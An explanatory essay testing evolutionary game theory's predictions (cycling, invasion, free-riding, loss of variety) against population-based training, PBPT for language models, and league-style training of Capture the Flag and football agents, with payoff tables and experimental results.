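# Population-Based Training and League Training as Tests of Evolutionary Game Theory

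## What evolutionary game theory predicts about a population of agents

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematics of populations whose members do well or badly depending on who else is present. It grew out of biology, where R. A. Fisher explained in 1930 why most mammals have about as many males as females. When females outnumber males, parents of sons can expect more grandchildren, so having sons is an advantage until the numbers even out. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, introduced the field's best-known concept, the evolutionarily stable strategy, while trying to explain why male snakes wrestle one another without using their fangs. The mathematics does not require genes. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, count learning, copying and even infection among the ways a strategy can spread.

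Engineers who train game-playing programs have built populations of this kind. Population-based training (PBT) trains several agents in parallel and periodically replaces weak ones with perturbed copies of strong ones. League training, which DeepMind used for AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, keeps a growing stock of past agents and trains new ones to beat them. Engineers wrote the rules of reproduction in both cases, so anyone with access to the records can compare the theory's predictions with what the population did.

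### Payoffs and equilibrium

A payoff table gives the average result of every strategy against every other. Maynard Smith and Price built theirs by simulation, playing 2,000 contests for each of the fifteen possible pairings of five fighting strategies. A win added 60 points and a serious injury subtracted 100, with smaller deductions for scratches and smaller bonuses for time saved. The table below shows four of the five strategies, and each number is the payoff to the strategy named on the left.

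| | against Mouse | against Hawk | against Retaliator | against Prober-Retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 29.0 | 19.5 | 29.0 | 17.2 |
| Hawk | 80.0 | −19.5 | −18.1 | −18.9 |
| Retaliator | 29.0 | −22.3 | 29.0 | 23.1 |
| Prober-Retaliator | 56.7 | −20.1 | 26.9 | 21.9 |

A Mouse never fights dangerously and runs from any opponent that does, while a Hawk always fights dangerously. A Retaliator fights dangerously only in response to a dangerous move. A Prober-Retaliator behaves like a Retaliator, except that it occasionally makes a dangerous move unprovoked and continues if the opponent doesn't retaliate.

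A Hawk averages 80.0 in a population of Mice, where a Mouse averages only 29.0, so Hawks multiply. In a population of Hawks, a Hawk averages −19.5, while a Mouse, which runs away, gets 19.5. If these were the only two types, their payoffs would be equal when Hawks made up about 57 per cent of the population. Biologists call this frequency-dependent fitness, and it is why we often can't say which type is best without knowing the mix of types in the population.

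In a zero-sum game, such as chess or a two-player match of StarCraft, one player's gain is always the other's loss. A contest between a Hawk and a Mouse is not zero-sum, because the payoffs do not cancel out. For both kinds of game, the usual solution is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. An equilibrium strategy may be mixed, meaning the player picks at random among several options with fixed probabilities. If mixed strategies are allowed, every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one Nash equilibrium. A population can produce the same mixture as a mixed strategy through the shares of agents playing each option, with 57 Hawks and 43 Mice in every hundred.

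### Evolutionarily stable strategies

A Nash equilibrium permits ties, and a tie can be enough to let a mutant in. Maynard Smith and Price therefore asked for more. Write E(A, B) for the average payoff to A against B. A resident strategy R is evolutionarily stable if two conditions hold for every other strategy M:

1. E(R, R) ≥ E(M, R). No mutant does better against the residents than they do against one another.
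2. If E(R, R) = E(M, R), then E(R, M) > E(M, M). Where a mutant ties against the residents, the residents do better against the mutant than the mutant does against its own kind.

Condition 1 alone makes R a Nash equilibrium. Condition 2 is needed because a mutant that ties with R can become common by chance, through drift, and how mutants do against each other then matters. So every evolutionarily stable strategy is a Nash equilibrium, but many Nash equilibria are not evolutionarily stable.

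Maynard Smith and Price named Retaliator as evolutionarily stable, while noting that Mouse does equally well against it. Retaliator narrowly fails the exact definition on their next page, because the two strategies also score the same against a Mouse, at 29.0 each in the table above. Mice can therefore become more common by drift in a population of Retaliators. Once they pass about 7 per cent, a Prober-Retaliator earns more than a Retaliator does (56.7 × 0.07 + 26.9 × 0.93 = 29.0). Maynard Smith and Price give the same 7 per cent as the point at which Prober-Retaliator becomes the main type.

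### The replicator equation and mutation

Evolutionary stability is a static test, with no account of how a population moves. For that, theorists most often turn to the replicator equation. Let x_i be the share of type i in the population, f_i its average payoff against the present mix, and f̄ the average payoff of the whole population. Then

dx_i/dt = x_i (f_i − f̄).

A type's share of the population grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average, and shrinks if its payoff is below average. The payoff f_i of type i is the sum of its entries in the payoff table, each weighted by that opponent's share of the population. This assumes that members meet at random. Hofbauer and Sigmund add that treating shares as smooth functions of time assumes an infinitely large population or an average over many populations.

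Breeding in proportion to fitness produces the replicator equation. So does imitation, if each member compares itself with another picked at random and, when the other did better, adopts its strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) credits Schlag with proving this in 1998. Other copying rules yield other equations, so the replicator equation may not describe a population whose copying rule an engineer chose for convenience.

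In the replicator equation, a type with a share of zero stays at zero, since its share x_i multiplies everything on the right-hand side. New types therefore need mutation. *Nonlinear Dynamics of the Rock-Paper-Scissors Game with Mutations* (Toupo and Strogatz, 2015) adds a mutation term to the equation. If three types have shares x, y and z, and each turns into each of the others at a rate μ, the type with share x gains μ(y + z) from the other two and loses 2μx to them.

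### Rock Paper Scissors

Rock-Paper-Scissors is the simplest case of strategies that beat one another in a ring: Paper beats Rock, Scissors beats Paper and Rock beats Scissors. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Every strategy averages 0 against an opponent who plays each throw a third of the time, so nobody gains by leaving this even mixture, and it is a Nash equilibrium. But it is not evolutionarily stable. A mutant that always plays Rock scores 0 against the mixture, the same as the mixture scores against itself, so condition 2 applies. The mixture must then score more against Rock than Rock scores against itself, but both scores are 0.

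In a population of pure Rock, Paper and Scissors players with shares r, p and s, Rock's payoff is s − p, because it beats Scissors and loses to Paper. Paper's payoff is r − s and Scissors' is p − r. The average payoff is zero, as in any symmetric zero-sum game, so each strategy's payoff is also its growth rate per head. The growth rate of the product r × p × s is the sum of these three rates, (s − p) + (r − s) + (p − r), which is zero, so the product stays constant. *The Replicator Dynamics of Zero-Sum Games Arise from a Novel Poisson Algebra* (Griffin, 2021) uses this conserved product to rebuild the whole dynamics.

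The product is largest, at 1/27, when the shares are even. A population that starts elsewhere keeps its smaller product, so it can neither reach the even mixture nor lose a type. For example, when half the population is Rock and a quarter each is Paper and Scissors, the product is 1/32. Rock's payoff is 0 and its share has peaked, while Paper is growing and Scissors is shrinking at the same rate. Paper will become the most common type, then Scissors, then Rock again, when the population will return to its starting shares.

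Small changes to the payoffs or the mutation rate can break these orbits. If a loss subtracts less than a win adds, the shares spiral in to the even mixture. If it subtracts more, they spiral out until each type in turn almost takes over and then almost dies out. Mutation pushes the shares back towards the even mixture. For a game in which a win adds 1, a loss subtracts 1 + ε, and every type mutates into every other at rate μ, Toupo and Strogatz report that the population settles at the even mixture if μ exceeds ε/18 and into a lasting cycle of fixed size if μ is smaller. In the zero-sum game ε is 0, so any such mutation damps the orbits.

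By contrast, *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008) shows that in a finite population, chance alone moves the shares outwards on average, by an amount per step that falls with the square of the population size. Suppose a loss subtracts half as much payoff as a win adds, so that an infinite population would spiral inwards. With selection at half strength, the paper's formula gives an inward pull stronger than this outward drift only above 170 members. *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann* (Boone and Piliouras, 2019) notes that updating in discrete steps instead of continuously also moves the population towards the edge.

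Evolutionary game theory allows a population's mix of strategies to spiral inward, follow a closed loop or spiral outward, so it rules out very little unless the tester specifies the payoffs, population size and mutation rate beforehand. A spiral where the textbook shows a closed loop therefore does not refute the theory by itself.

### Four predictions

A game is transitive if A beating B and B beating C implies that A beats C, and cyclic if the chain can loop. In a cyclic game, the shares of each type should cycle, and the next type to rise should be the one that beats the type now in the majority. Boone and Piliouras extend the prediction of recurrence well beyond three strategies. They show that in any zero-sum game within one population that has an equilibrium using every strategy, the shares return arbitrarily close to their starting values infinitely often, from almost every starting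 point. With many strategies the path need not be a simple loop, so a tester should look for these returns as well as for a regular period.

A rare newcomer should invade if it is a better reply to the residents, meaning that it earns more against them than they earn against one another. Its share should then grow, however small it is at first. A newcomer that earns less should die out if its share stays below a threshold called the invasion barrier, but may spread above it. In a finite population, chance also matters, so the theory gives a probability of fixation, which is the probability that the newcomer takes over the whole population.

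Free-riders should spread through a population whose members meet at random. Suppose a cooperator gives up c so that its partner gains a larger benefit b, while a defector gives up nothing. Both types meet cooperators equally often, so they receive the same benefits on average, and the cooperator ends up worse off by c. If x is the share of cooperators, the replicator equation becomes dx/dt = −c x(1 − x), so whenever defectors are present, the share of cooperators falls toward zero. Everyone then gets a payoff of 0, whereas each would get b − c if all cooperated. This result depends on random meetings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes simulations by Nowak and May in which players met only their neighbours on a grid, and cooperators and defectors coexisted for some payoffs.

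Variety should shrink, through both selection and chance. Selection removes any strategy that does worse than some other strategy against every opponent, and in zero-sum games it also removes every strategy that no equilibrium uses. Chance reduces variety even when all members are equally fit. In a population of N such members under copying and replacement, one member's descendants eventually fill the whole population, and each member has a 1/N chance of being that ancestor. Only mutation, or a mechanism that an engineer adds, restores variety. In a small population, the loss of variety works against the first prediction, because a Rock Paper Scissors cycle that drifts outwards ends when one of the three types dies out.

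### Learning agents as test cases

The agents in these populations are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable values called weights. A network takes in an observation, such as the part of a battlefield that a player can see, and returns a probability for each possible action. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts, the environment returns a reward, and an algorithm changes the weights to raise the total reward the agent can expect over time (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*). The algorithm usually works by gradient descent, which moves each weight a little in whichever direction improves the result. A hyperparameter is a setting that gradient descent does not adjust, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of those moves. In evolutionary terms, the weights are the genotype, but unlike an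 organism's genotype, they keep changing between one copying and the next.

Engineers often summarise an agent's strength as an Elo rating, a single number best known from chess. The difference between two ratings gives the expected result of a match, with a 200-point lead corresponding to a score of about 76 per cent for the stronger player. This works as long as strength is transitive. If three agents beat one another in a ring, Elo gives them all the same rating and so predicts an even match between any two. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives an example in which agent C wins most of its matches against both A and B, yet Elo rates C level with A. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) demonstrates that Elo fails because it averages away the cyclic part of the payoff table. A rising Elo curve is therefore poor evidence against cycling, and testing for it requires the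 full payoff table.

Trained populations have advantages over wild ones for testing the theory. Biologists have found Rock Paper Scissors relations among strains of the bacterium *E. coli* and among the mating strategies of side-blotched lizards, but they have to infer the payoffs and the rule of inheritance from observation. In a trained population, engineers write the copying rule themselves in a few lines of code. They can store every ancestor if they have the disk space, and they can match any two agents, including pairs that never met in training, as many times as they need to estimate the payoffs precisely. Maynard Smith and Price could run such contests only between strategies they had invented themselves.

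Experimenters can also rerun the population without selection to test whether selection caused the change in behaviour. In a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, language models played a donation game over ten generations, and the better-performing half survived each time. Cooperation rose among agents built on one model and fell among agents built on another. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged that they could not rule out a bias in how new agents wrote their strategies, which would shift behaviour even without selection. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) includes a neutral condition without selection.

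*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) measured how three types of language-model agent fared against one another and fed the payoffs into the replicator equation. In one game, the equation predicted that a single type would take over from almost any starting mix. This forecast doesn't test the theory, because no agents reproduced. A test requires a population in which strong agents actually replace weak ones.

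## Copying, perturbing and culling agents on a fixed task

Engineers first used population-based training to choose hyperparameters, such as the learning rate. These settings strongly affect how well a network performs, and their best values often change during training. Random search, a common method, trains many networks side by side with different settings and keeps the best one, so most of the computing goes into networks that nobody will use. Tuning one run after another uses fewer machines but takes many times as long. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that starts like random search but moves computing from weak networks to strong ones while training is still under way.

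### The algorithm

Each member of the population consists of a network's weights, its hyperparameters and its latest score. At the start, the weights are random and the hyperparameters come from ranges the engineer chose. Every member then repeats the same five steps. When training ends, the engineer keeps the member with the highest score.

1. Train the weights by gradient descent, using the member's current hyperparameters.
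2. Evaluate the network on the measure that matters in the end. Gradient descent may be improving some other quantity, because it needs one that changes smoothly with the weights. The evaluation has no such restriction.
3. Decide whether the member is ready for a change. It must have trained long enough since the last one for its settings to show their effect.
4. Compare the member's score with the others' and, if it is doing badly, overwrite its weights and hyperparameters with those of a better member.
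5. Perturb the copied hyperparameters, leave the weights as they are, and return to training.

Jaderberg and colleagues call the fourth step "exploit", but game theorists use that word for taking advantage of an opponent's weakness, so "copy step" is less ambiguous. The members don't wait for one another, because each needs only the others' scores and saved weights, which it can read from shared storage. With enough machines, the whole run takes about as long as training a single network.

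The readiness rule is usually a fixed interval, between 1 and 10 million steps of play in the reinforcement learning experiments and 2,000 weight updates in the translation experiment. For the copy step, Jaderberg and colleagues tried three rules. Truncation selection ranks the whole population, and each member in the bottom 20 per cent copies the weights of one picked at random from the top 20 per cent, while the other members carry on training. In a binary tournament, each member is compared with another picked at random and copies it if the other's score is higher. T-test selection also compares a member with one picked at random, but the member copies the other only if the other's average reward over its last ten episodes is higher by a statistically significant margin. In the one comparison with full figures, on image generation, truncation selection did slightly better than the tournament.

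One way to perturb hyperparameters is to multiply each one by 0.8 or 1.2 at random, which keeps the search close to values that have already worked. The other is to redraw each one from its original range with some probability, which allows large changes.

In evolutionary terms, a copy step is one death and one birth, and a perturbation is a mutation. Unlike an animal, a copy starts with everything its parent has learned. Biologists call this Lamarckian inheritance. Mutation acts only on the hyperparameters, and the weights change only through training and copying.

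### Two workers and one hill

Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a small problem. A network has two weights, a and b, and its true score is 1.2 − (a² + b²). The best possible score is therefore 1.2, with both weights at zero. Two workers start at a = b = 0.9, where the score is −0.42. Gradient descent cannot use the true score and instead optimizes 1.2 − (h₁a² + h₂b²), where h₁ and h₂ are hyperparameters. The first worker has h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, so its training shrinks only a. The second has the reverse settings and shrinks only b. Without copying or perturbation, each worker brings one weight to zero but leaves the other at 0.9, so its score stops at 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39.

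Now the weaker worker copies the stronger one's weights every four training steps but keeps its own hyperparameters. If four steps halve whichever weight a worker is shrinking, the workers stand at (0.45, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.45) after the first four and tie at 0.19. If the second then copies the first, both are at (0.45, 0.9). Four steps later, the first worker has reached (0.225, 0.9) and scores 0.34, while the second has reached (0.45, 0.45) and scores 0.80. The first copies the second, and both weights are now half what they were at the start. Each further eight steps halve both again, and the score climbs towards 1.2.

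When Jaderberg and colleagues ran each half of the procedure by itself, copying accounted for most of the gain and perturbing added a small improvement. Copying helps because a worker that can make progress on b receives the progress another worker has made on a. Neither worker could make both kinds of progress alone, and copying combines them without changing any hyperparameter. Small perturbations without copying change each worker's direction only slightly.

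That result depends on the two workers staying different. If a worker copies hyperparameters along with weights, as the full algorithm requires, both end up shrinking the same weight and copying alone gets stuck. *Visualizing Population Based Training (PBT) Hyperparameter Optimization*, a tutorial for the open-source library Ray, runs such a version, with one of the squares weighted by three quarters. After the first copy step, both workers had h₁ = 0. The perturbation multiplied it by 1.2, which left it at zero, just as a type with no members stays at zero in the replicator equation. At the second copy step, the program by chance redrew h₁ as 0.92. By the third, the worker with that value was ahead, and the other worker copied it eleven times in a row. Both finished within 0.0001 of the maximum, while two workers with fixed settings stopped at 0.39 and 0.59.

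### The 2017 experiments

Jaderberg and colleagues then tried PBT on five tasks. Three involved reinforcement learning: navigating the three-dimensional rooms of DeepMind Lab, playing Atari games and playing short exercises in StarCraft II. The fourth was translation from English to German, which they scored with BLEU, a standard measure of how closely a translation matches a human one. The fifth was image generation, which they scored with the Inception score, computed by another network from the generated pictures.

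| Task | Members | Without PBT | With PBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Lab, 15 levels | 40 | 93% of human score | 106% |
| Atari, 4 games | 80 | 147% of human score | 181% |
| StarCraft II, 6 exercises | 30 | 36% of human score | 39% |
| Translation, BLEU | 32 | 22.30 | 22.65 |
| Image generation, Inception score | 45 | 6.45 | 6.89 |

In the reinforcement learning tasks, the baseline was random search with the same number of workers and the same amount of training, and the scores are those of the best member. The translation baseline was harder to beat because other researchers had already tuned its settings extensively, and the gain was small. In the image experiment, the copy step selected on a version of the Inception score computed by a different, smaller network, so the improvement in the table is not just a result of selecting on the reported score.

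The populations also found schedules that people had not tried. In machine translation, the dropout rate, which is the fraction of the network randomly switched off during training, rose almost tenfold, fell back to its starting value and then slowly climbed again. The learning rate followed a path much like the hand-designed schedule, starting small, jumping by a factor of a thousand and then decaying.

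### Which parts of the procedure matter

On Atari, Jaderberg and colleagues varied the population from 10 to 80 members. With 10 members, PBT did worse than random search on two of the four games. With 20 or more it did better on all four, and its lead on Ms. Pac-Man grew from 8 per cent with 20 members to 38 per cent with 80. They concluded that 20 to 40 members are enough for a consistent gain. The members of a small population soon become near relatives, which leaves little variation to select from.

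They also tried copying only the weights and copying only the hyperparameters, with 20 members on four DeepMind Lab levels. When they copied only the weights, each member kept the hyperparameters it had drawn at the start.

| Level | Random search | Hyperparameters only | Weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-match | 42.6 | 14.5 | 56.0 | 53.2 |
| Watermaze | 27.9 | 33.2 | 34.6 | 36.8 |
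| Horseshoe colour | 77.4 | 44.2 | 56.3 | 87.5 |
| Maze with random goal | 82.2 | 81.5 | 74.2 | 96.1 |

Copying both weights and hyperparameters beat random search on all four levels. Copying weights alone beat it on two and lost on the other two, so the lesson of the two-worker example only partly applies. One likely reason is that good weights can be copied into a member whose learning rate doesn't suit them. Copying hyperparameters alone did worst, beating random search on only one level.

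Jaderberg and colleagues tested whether the changing schedules mattered by using a population's final hyperparameters unchanged for a whole run. This performed worse than full PBT. The test is rather easy for PBT to pass, since a learning rate that has fallen during training is probably too low for a network that is just starting.

Later researchers found that PBT's advantage over random search is less general than the 2017 results suggest. In *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots using PBT with a population of 32 and a copy step every million training steps. After 50 million steps, PBT matched or beat random search on most of the five robots. After a billion, it was behind on four, and on one walking robot it scored 3,870 to random search's 7,005. Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021) had already warned in *Faster Improvement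 Rate Population Based Training* that greedy copying, which favours whatever scores best now, can lower performance later.

Doulazmi and colleagues also repeated the weights-only test with the same fixed hyperparameters for every member. The members then differed only in their random seeds, so any advantage one had over another was luck. Copying still raised scores on two of the robots, and on both, PBT did worse when it also tuned hyperparameters. The researchers conclude that a good part of what population methods gain comes from spreading lucky runs.

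The interval between copy steps also matters, and the best one depends on the task. Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman ran several versions of PBT with eight members each in *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (2025). The best interval was 10 or 33 per cent of the run on one simulated robot, and 1 or 3 per cent on another. The same researchers compared five versions of PBT in *To be greedy, or not to be* (2025) and found none that was best throughout.

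### Population-Based Post-Training for language models

Until recently, hardly anyone had used PBT on large language models. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) applied it to the stage at which an already trained model practises on problems whose answers a program can check. The method, PBPT, trains eight copies of one model in parallel, each on four graphics processors. The models are small by current standards, with 4 or 9 billion weights. All eight copies are given the same settings, and the program mutates those of five or six at the start.

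The first difficulty is comparing the learners fairly. A change of settings can make a training step many times slower, so comparing learners after equal numbers of steps would ignore differences in running time, and comparing their latest versions would favour whichever learner had used the most computing. PBPT therefore tracks each learner's running time. When a learner finishes an evaluation, the program compares it with the most recent record of each other learner at an equal or shorter running time. A learner that copies another's weights keeps its own running time.

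The program then ranks the learners. With all eight present, the top three always carry on unchanged, and only the bottom two are candidates for intervention. What happens to those two depends on how far they are behind the best learner:

- If the gap exceeds the replacement threshold, the learner is overwritten. The threshold is one standard deviation of the population's scores or 5 per cent of the best score, whichever is larger.
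- If the gap exceeds only the mutation threshold, the learner keeps its weights and gets new settings. This threshold is a tenth of a standard deviation or 2 per cent of the best score, whichever is larger.
- If the gap is smaller still, nothing happens.

For example, if the best learner solves 60 per cent of the validation problems and the standard deviation is 4 points, the thresholds are 4 points and 1.2 points. A learner at 55 per cent gets new weights, one at 58 per cent gets new settings, and one at 59 per cent is left alone.

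A replaced learner draws its donor at random from a pool. The pool holds the current top three and up to ten older records that match or beat the current best score and used no more running time than the recipient. These older records can come from any learner, including the recipient, so an ancestor that has died out can still leave descendants. The recipient copies the donor's weights, and for each setting it keeps its own value or takes the donor's with equal probability. The program then mutates the resulting settings. In the main experiments, each setting has a 20 per cent chance of changing, and numerical ones go up or down by a factor between 1.1 and 1.5.

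Xu and colleagues replace learners less readily than ordinary PBT does because the learners' scores are noisy. They keep the validation sets small so that evaluation doesn't take too much computing away from training. The set for AppWorld, one of their benchmarks, has 55 tasks, each attempted twice. With only 110 attempts, the score of a learner that succeeds 80 per cent of the time can have a standard error of up to about 4 points from chance alone. Truncation selection uses only ranks, so it would overwrite the bottom two learners even if all eight were equally good. Each such mistake replaces one set of weights with a copy of another, which makes the population less varied without improving it. Mutating a learner's settings is a milder response, because the learner keeps what it has learned. T-test selection deals with the same problem by requiring a significant difference before any copying.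 PBPT also waits at least 40 minutes of running time between changes to the same learner.

Of the four benchmarks, Enigmata consists of logic puzzles, and Nemotron mixes science questions, mathematics, programming and formatting tasks. In Gaia2 the model acts as a personal assistant with email and a calendar, and in AppWorld it writes code to operate simulated apps. Xu and colleagues compared PBPT with eight independent learners that had the same computing budget. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved, averaged over the last fifth of training. "Best" means the learner with the highest validation score.

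| Test set | Independent, mean of 8 | PBPT, mean of 8 | Independent, best | PBPT, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enigmata | 75.4 | 77.6 | 78.0 | 78.1 |
| Nemotron | 49.3 | 60.6 | 56.8 | 62.0 |
| AppWorld, normal | 77.0 | 84.7 | 78.5 | 86.9 |
| AppWorld, challenge | 56.8 | 63.2 | 68.4 | 64.2 |

PBPT was also ahead on average on Gaia2, for which Xu and colleagues plot curves but give no final figures. The averages improved everywhere, partly because copying improves the weakest learners. The best learner matters more to someone who wants a single good model, and its results ranged from a gain of 8 points to a loss of 4. A second Nemotron population with a different random seed averaged 59.8, close to the first. The search also covered the evaluation temperature, which sets how random the model's answers are and so can raise a score without better training. With that temperature fixed, PBPT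 still averaged 58.6 on Nemotron.

Copying again improved results more than mutation did. When Xu and colleagues started Enigmata learners from deliberately poor settings, independent training fell to an average of 40.9 per cent, while copying without mutation reached 70.1 and the full method 76.4. From well-tuned settings, mutation made no difference. On Nemotron, mutation without copying averaged 52.2, only 3 points above independent training.

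Xu and colleagues tested whether PBPT's gain came only from finding better settings, which could then be used without a population. They combined the final settings of the Nemotron population into one set, taking the median of each numerical setting and the majority choice for everything else. They then trained eight new learners from the original model with these settings fixed. The new learners did better than the first independent group but worse than PBPT. Better settings therefore explain part of the gain. The rest must come from copying weights or from changing the settings during training, and this test can't separate the two.

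### Selection without a game

In all these experiments, each member's score depends only on that member and the task, so PBT on a fixed task involves selection but no game between members. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (Borghi, Im and Pareschi, 2026) describes PBT as a selection-mutation equation in which fitness is a function of a member's own weights and hyperparameters. In the Hawk-Dove game, by contrast, a Hawk's payoff depends on how many of its opponents are Hawks.

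The difference decides which predictions a population can test. Suppose the payoffs f_i in the replicator equation are constants. The ratio between the shares of two types then grows or shrinks at the rate f_i − f_j, whoever else is present, so the type with the highest score always wins in the end. The average payoff changes at the rate

df̄/dt = Σ x_i (f_i − f̄)²,

which is the variance of the payoffs and can't be negative. As long as the types differ in payoff, the average keeps rising, and the population can never return to an earlier mix. In Rock Paper Scissors the average stays at zero while the shares go round and round.

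Under truncation selection, a member's survival does depend on the others, because a score that is safe in a weak population may fall in the bottom fifth of a strong one. But members compete only for places in the population. Their order on the task stays the same whichever of them is common, and a cycle can occur only if that order changes.

Selection on a fixed score therefore cannot produce cycling or free-riding, because no member can gain at another's expense or benefit from another's effort. Invasion becomes trivial because a newcomer with a higher score tends to spread, with no invasion barrier. The loss of variety is the only one of the four predictions left to test.

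Real PBT runs can still look like games. Training keeps changing the scores, and settings that help early on may do harm later. In the translation experiment, the dropout rate rose, fell and rose again, and Xu and colleagues found that two rival training algorithms persisted side by side in their Enigmata population. A tester who saw only the population shares might mistake the dropout pattern for a cycle and the coexisting algorithms for a stable mixture. Even in image generation, where one network makes pictures and a second tries to tell them from real ones, the game takes place only inside each member of the population. Each member contains both networks, and the copy step copies them together.

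An experimenter can check whether the members of any population are playing a game by scoring a saved member, replacing the other members and scoring the saved member again without further training. On a fixed task, the two scores differ only by noise. If they differ by more, the members are playing a game.

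## Copying and culling agents that are scored against one another

When members are scored by playing one another, each copy step replaces one opponent with a duplicate of another, which changes every member's expected score. Cycling and free-riding then become possible. Engineers have built such populations for video games, simulated football and, in 2026, language models.

### Capture the Flag

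In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents together on a version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two try to carry each other's flag back to their own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Tagging an opponent sends it back to its base and makes it drop any flag it is carrying. The agents see only the screen's pixels and their game points, and the map changes from game to game. Each agent trained for about 450,000 games.

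For each game, the program picks one agent at random and then three others, favouring those whose Elo ratings predict an even match with the first. An agent that the first is expected to beat five times in six is about a seventh as likely to be picked as one with the same rating as the first. The program then splits the four into teams at random.

From time to time, the program compares each agent with another from the population, using their ratings to estimate the probability that a team of two copies of the first would beat two copies of the second. Jaderberg and colleagues write that the losing agent copies the better one if an agent's estimated win probability is below 70 per cent. Taken literally, this could make an agent expected to win 60 per cent of its games the loser. They more likely mean that the weaker agent copies the stronger one when the stronger one's chance of winning reaches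 70 per cent, which corresponds to a rating gap of about 74 points per agent. Anyone modelling this population would have to decide which rule applies, because the threshold sets the strength of selection.

The weaker agent copies the stronger agent's weights, hyperparameters and internal rewards. Nearly every inherited setting then has a 5 per cent chance of moving up or down by 20 per cent. An agent must play 1,000 games between copy steps, which limits it to about 450 of them in the whole run.

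Each agent in the population has its own internal rewards for 13 events, such as picking up a flag or conceding a capture, because one match result every five minutes is too little to learn from. Agents that trained by self-play on wins and losses alone learned nothing. Gradient descent trains the weights to earn the internal rewards, while the copy step selects for winning matches. An agent with badly chosen rewards learns behavior that doesn't win matches, so it is replaced by a copy of a better agent. The reward for picking up the flag was large early in training and later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for conceding a capture doubled.

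To find out which parts of the system mattered, Jaderberg and colleagues trained simpler versions of it. In one test, two copies of the same agent collected flags with no opponents on the map. The score doesn't depend on who else is in the population, so the versions are easy to compare.

| Version | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Scripted bots supplied with the game | 14 |
| Self-play, Quake's standard points as rewards | 9 |
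| Population, standard points | 14 |
| Population, evolved rewards | 23 |
| Population, evolved rewards, network with a fast and a slow part | 37 |

Moving from self-play to a population raised the score from 9 to 14. This step doesn't isolate the effect of selection, because the population also gave each agent a variety of partners and opponents. Training a population without copying would separate the two effects, but they didn't do this. Evolved rewards brought a larger gain, from 14 to 23. Evolution may account for only part of that gain, because the evolved rewards start with a value for every event, while Quake's standard points give nothing for 7 of the 13 events, including captures by the opponents.

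In a tournament with 40 experienced players, a pair of full agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans. The agents' faster reactions explain some of this gap, since they responded to a new opponent in 258 milliseconds and the humans in 559. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019) also reports a follow-up in which agents were trained with a built-in delay of 267 milliseconds, and strong human players still won only 21 per cent of their games against them.

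Two professional games testers nevertheless found a weakness. Playing on a single map that the agents had not trained on, the testers learned within six hours to win consistently by working out the agents' favourite routes and avoiding them. When the map changed every game, the testers won only 25 per cent of games. Selection inside the population had not removed this weakness, probably because the weakness did not make agents lose training games. Each of those games used a new map, so no agent had the chance to study another's routes.

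The tactic of following a teammate became common midway through training and then mostly disappeared, while defending the home base returned towards the end. Frequency-dependent selection could produce this pattern, but so could ordinary learning, if a tactic that helps beginners is useless to experts. Defending also returned while the internal penalty for conceding a capture was growing.

### Ratings as a measure of fitness

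An agent's rating approximates its average payoff, which is the measure of fitness in the replicator equation, if agents meet at random and the rating is up to date. Under matchmaking by skill, agents don't meet at random. Elo adjusts for the strength of the opponents an agent has met, but the adjustment depends on results being transitive. When results are cyclic, even an accurate rating can mislead an engineer who wants the strongest agent.

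*Re-evaluating Evaluation* gives an example with three agents. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99 per cent of the time, so all three have the same rating. If a second copy of C is added and matches between identical agents count as even, B's average win rate against the four members rises to 62 per cent, C's stays at 50 and A's falls to 38. B now looks like the best agent, although none of the agents plays differently.

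Suppose the lowest-rated member now copies the highest-rated one, so A becomes a second B. The two Bs beat the two Cs almost every time, so the Cs copy B as well. After three copy steps the population consists entirely of B. Training has removed A, the only agent that could beat B, which it does in 99 per cent of their games. The ratings were correct by the standard of the replicator equation, because B was the fittest type when half the population was C. In an infinite population, a few As would have survived and multiplied once B was common, but a population of four is too small to keep a small share of As.

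Trained agents do form such rings. In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019), Liu, Lever and colleagues trained 32 agents to play two-a-side football in a physics simulator. They picked all four players of each match at random, as the replicator equation assumes, and an agent became a candidate for replacement when its expected win rate against another fell below 47 per cent. For evaluation, they held a tournament of a million matches among ten teams from earlier training runs. Team A won or drew 59.7 per cent of its matches against B, B won or drew 71.1 per cent against C, and C won or drew 65.3 per cent against A.

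These percentages include draws, so they don't prove a cycle by themselves. But Liu and colleagues also computed the equilibrium mixture of the ten teams, which consisted of A, B and C. Barring exact ties, three teams can form such a mixture only if they beat one another in a ring. B ranked first by Elo rating and A fifth, which implied a 62 per cent chance that B would beat A. If both had been in one population, A's expected win rate of 38 per cent would have marked it for replacement by B, which it seems to beat. Under the Capture the Flag rule, on the likelier reading, A would have been kept. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* reports a similar ring among two versions of the Go program AlphaGo and a rival called Zen, where Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

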